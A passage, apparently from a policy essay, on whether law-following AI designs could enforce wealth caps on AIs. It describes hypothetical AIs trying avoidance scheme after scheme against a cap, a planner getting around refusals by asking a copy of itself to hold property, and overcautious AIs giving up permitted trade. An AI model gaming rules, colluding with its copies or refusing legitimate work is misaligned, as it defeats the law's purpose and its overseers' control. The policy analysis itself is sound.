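Developers could also try to build AIs that don't want to defeat the cap. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to obey human laws. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that such agents would refuse to break the law even to help the people they work for. This fits long-established agency law, which assumes that agents keep their own duty to obey the law. An AI that holds wealth is in a different position, because the temptation to defeat the cap comes from its own goals, not an employer's orders.

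An AI that refused every illegal act could still get around a wealth cap. Trying an abusive arrangement is not usually a crime, even under a general anti-avoidance rule (GAAR), so the AI could try scheme after scheme and keep the gains from any that officials failed to challenge.

The AI would therefore need to follow the cap's purpose as well as its words. The workshop considered whether a law-following AI should be "a textualist or a purposivist" and left the question open. A purposivist AI would have to work out what the legislature wanted, even where Choi thinks there is no answer. It would also need to predict what courts would decide, which is the same skill that lets a planner stay just within the legal limit. Better legal reasoning therefore helps only if the AI is also willing to stay well clear of that limit.

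Developers would have to decide how cautious the AI should be. According to the workshop proceedings, people often resent perfect enforcement, even of laws they support. An AI that treated any dollar it was unsure about as forbidden might give up trade that the legislature wanted to encourage.

Someone also has to check that the design works. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, argue that before giving AI agents government power, it is essential to verify that they obey the law even when instructed to break it. Checking for avoidance is harder than checking for crime, because a tester might not recognise a superhuman planner's scheme. The loophole experiments also suggest that a model that shows restraint in one setting may not show it in another.

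The approach helps least with the AIs that a cap is meant to restrain. In the proceedings, O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that law-following AI depends partly on developers' ability to align AI systems, and that property rights for AIs might be an alternative if law-following designs don't arrive in time. Salib and Goldstein's argument for those rights assumes an AI whose developers failed to control its goals. If developers could reliably make that AI care about a cap's purpose, they could probably have given it safer goals in the first place. Otherwise, they have little reason to trust it to respect the cap.

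Law-following AIs could still protect a cap by refusing to hold property for a planner. If 95 per cent of AIs refused, the planner would have to ask 20 on average to find one that agreed, and any that refused could report it. Refusals would do little to stop a planner that could ask a copy of itself to hold the property.
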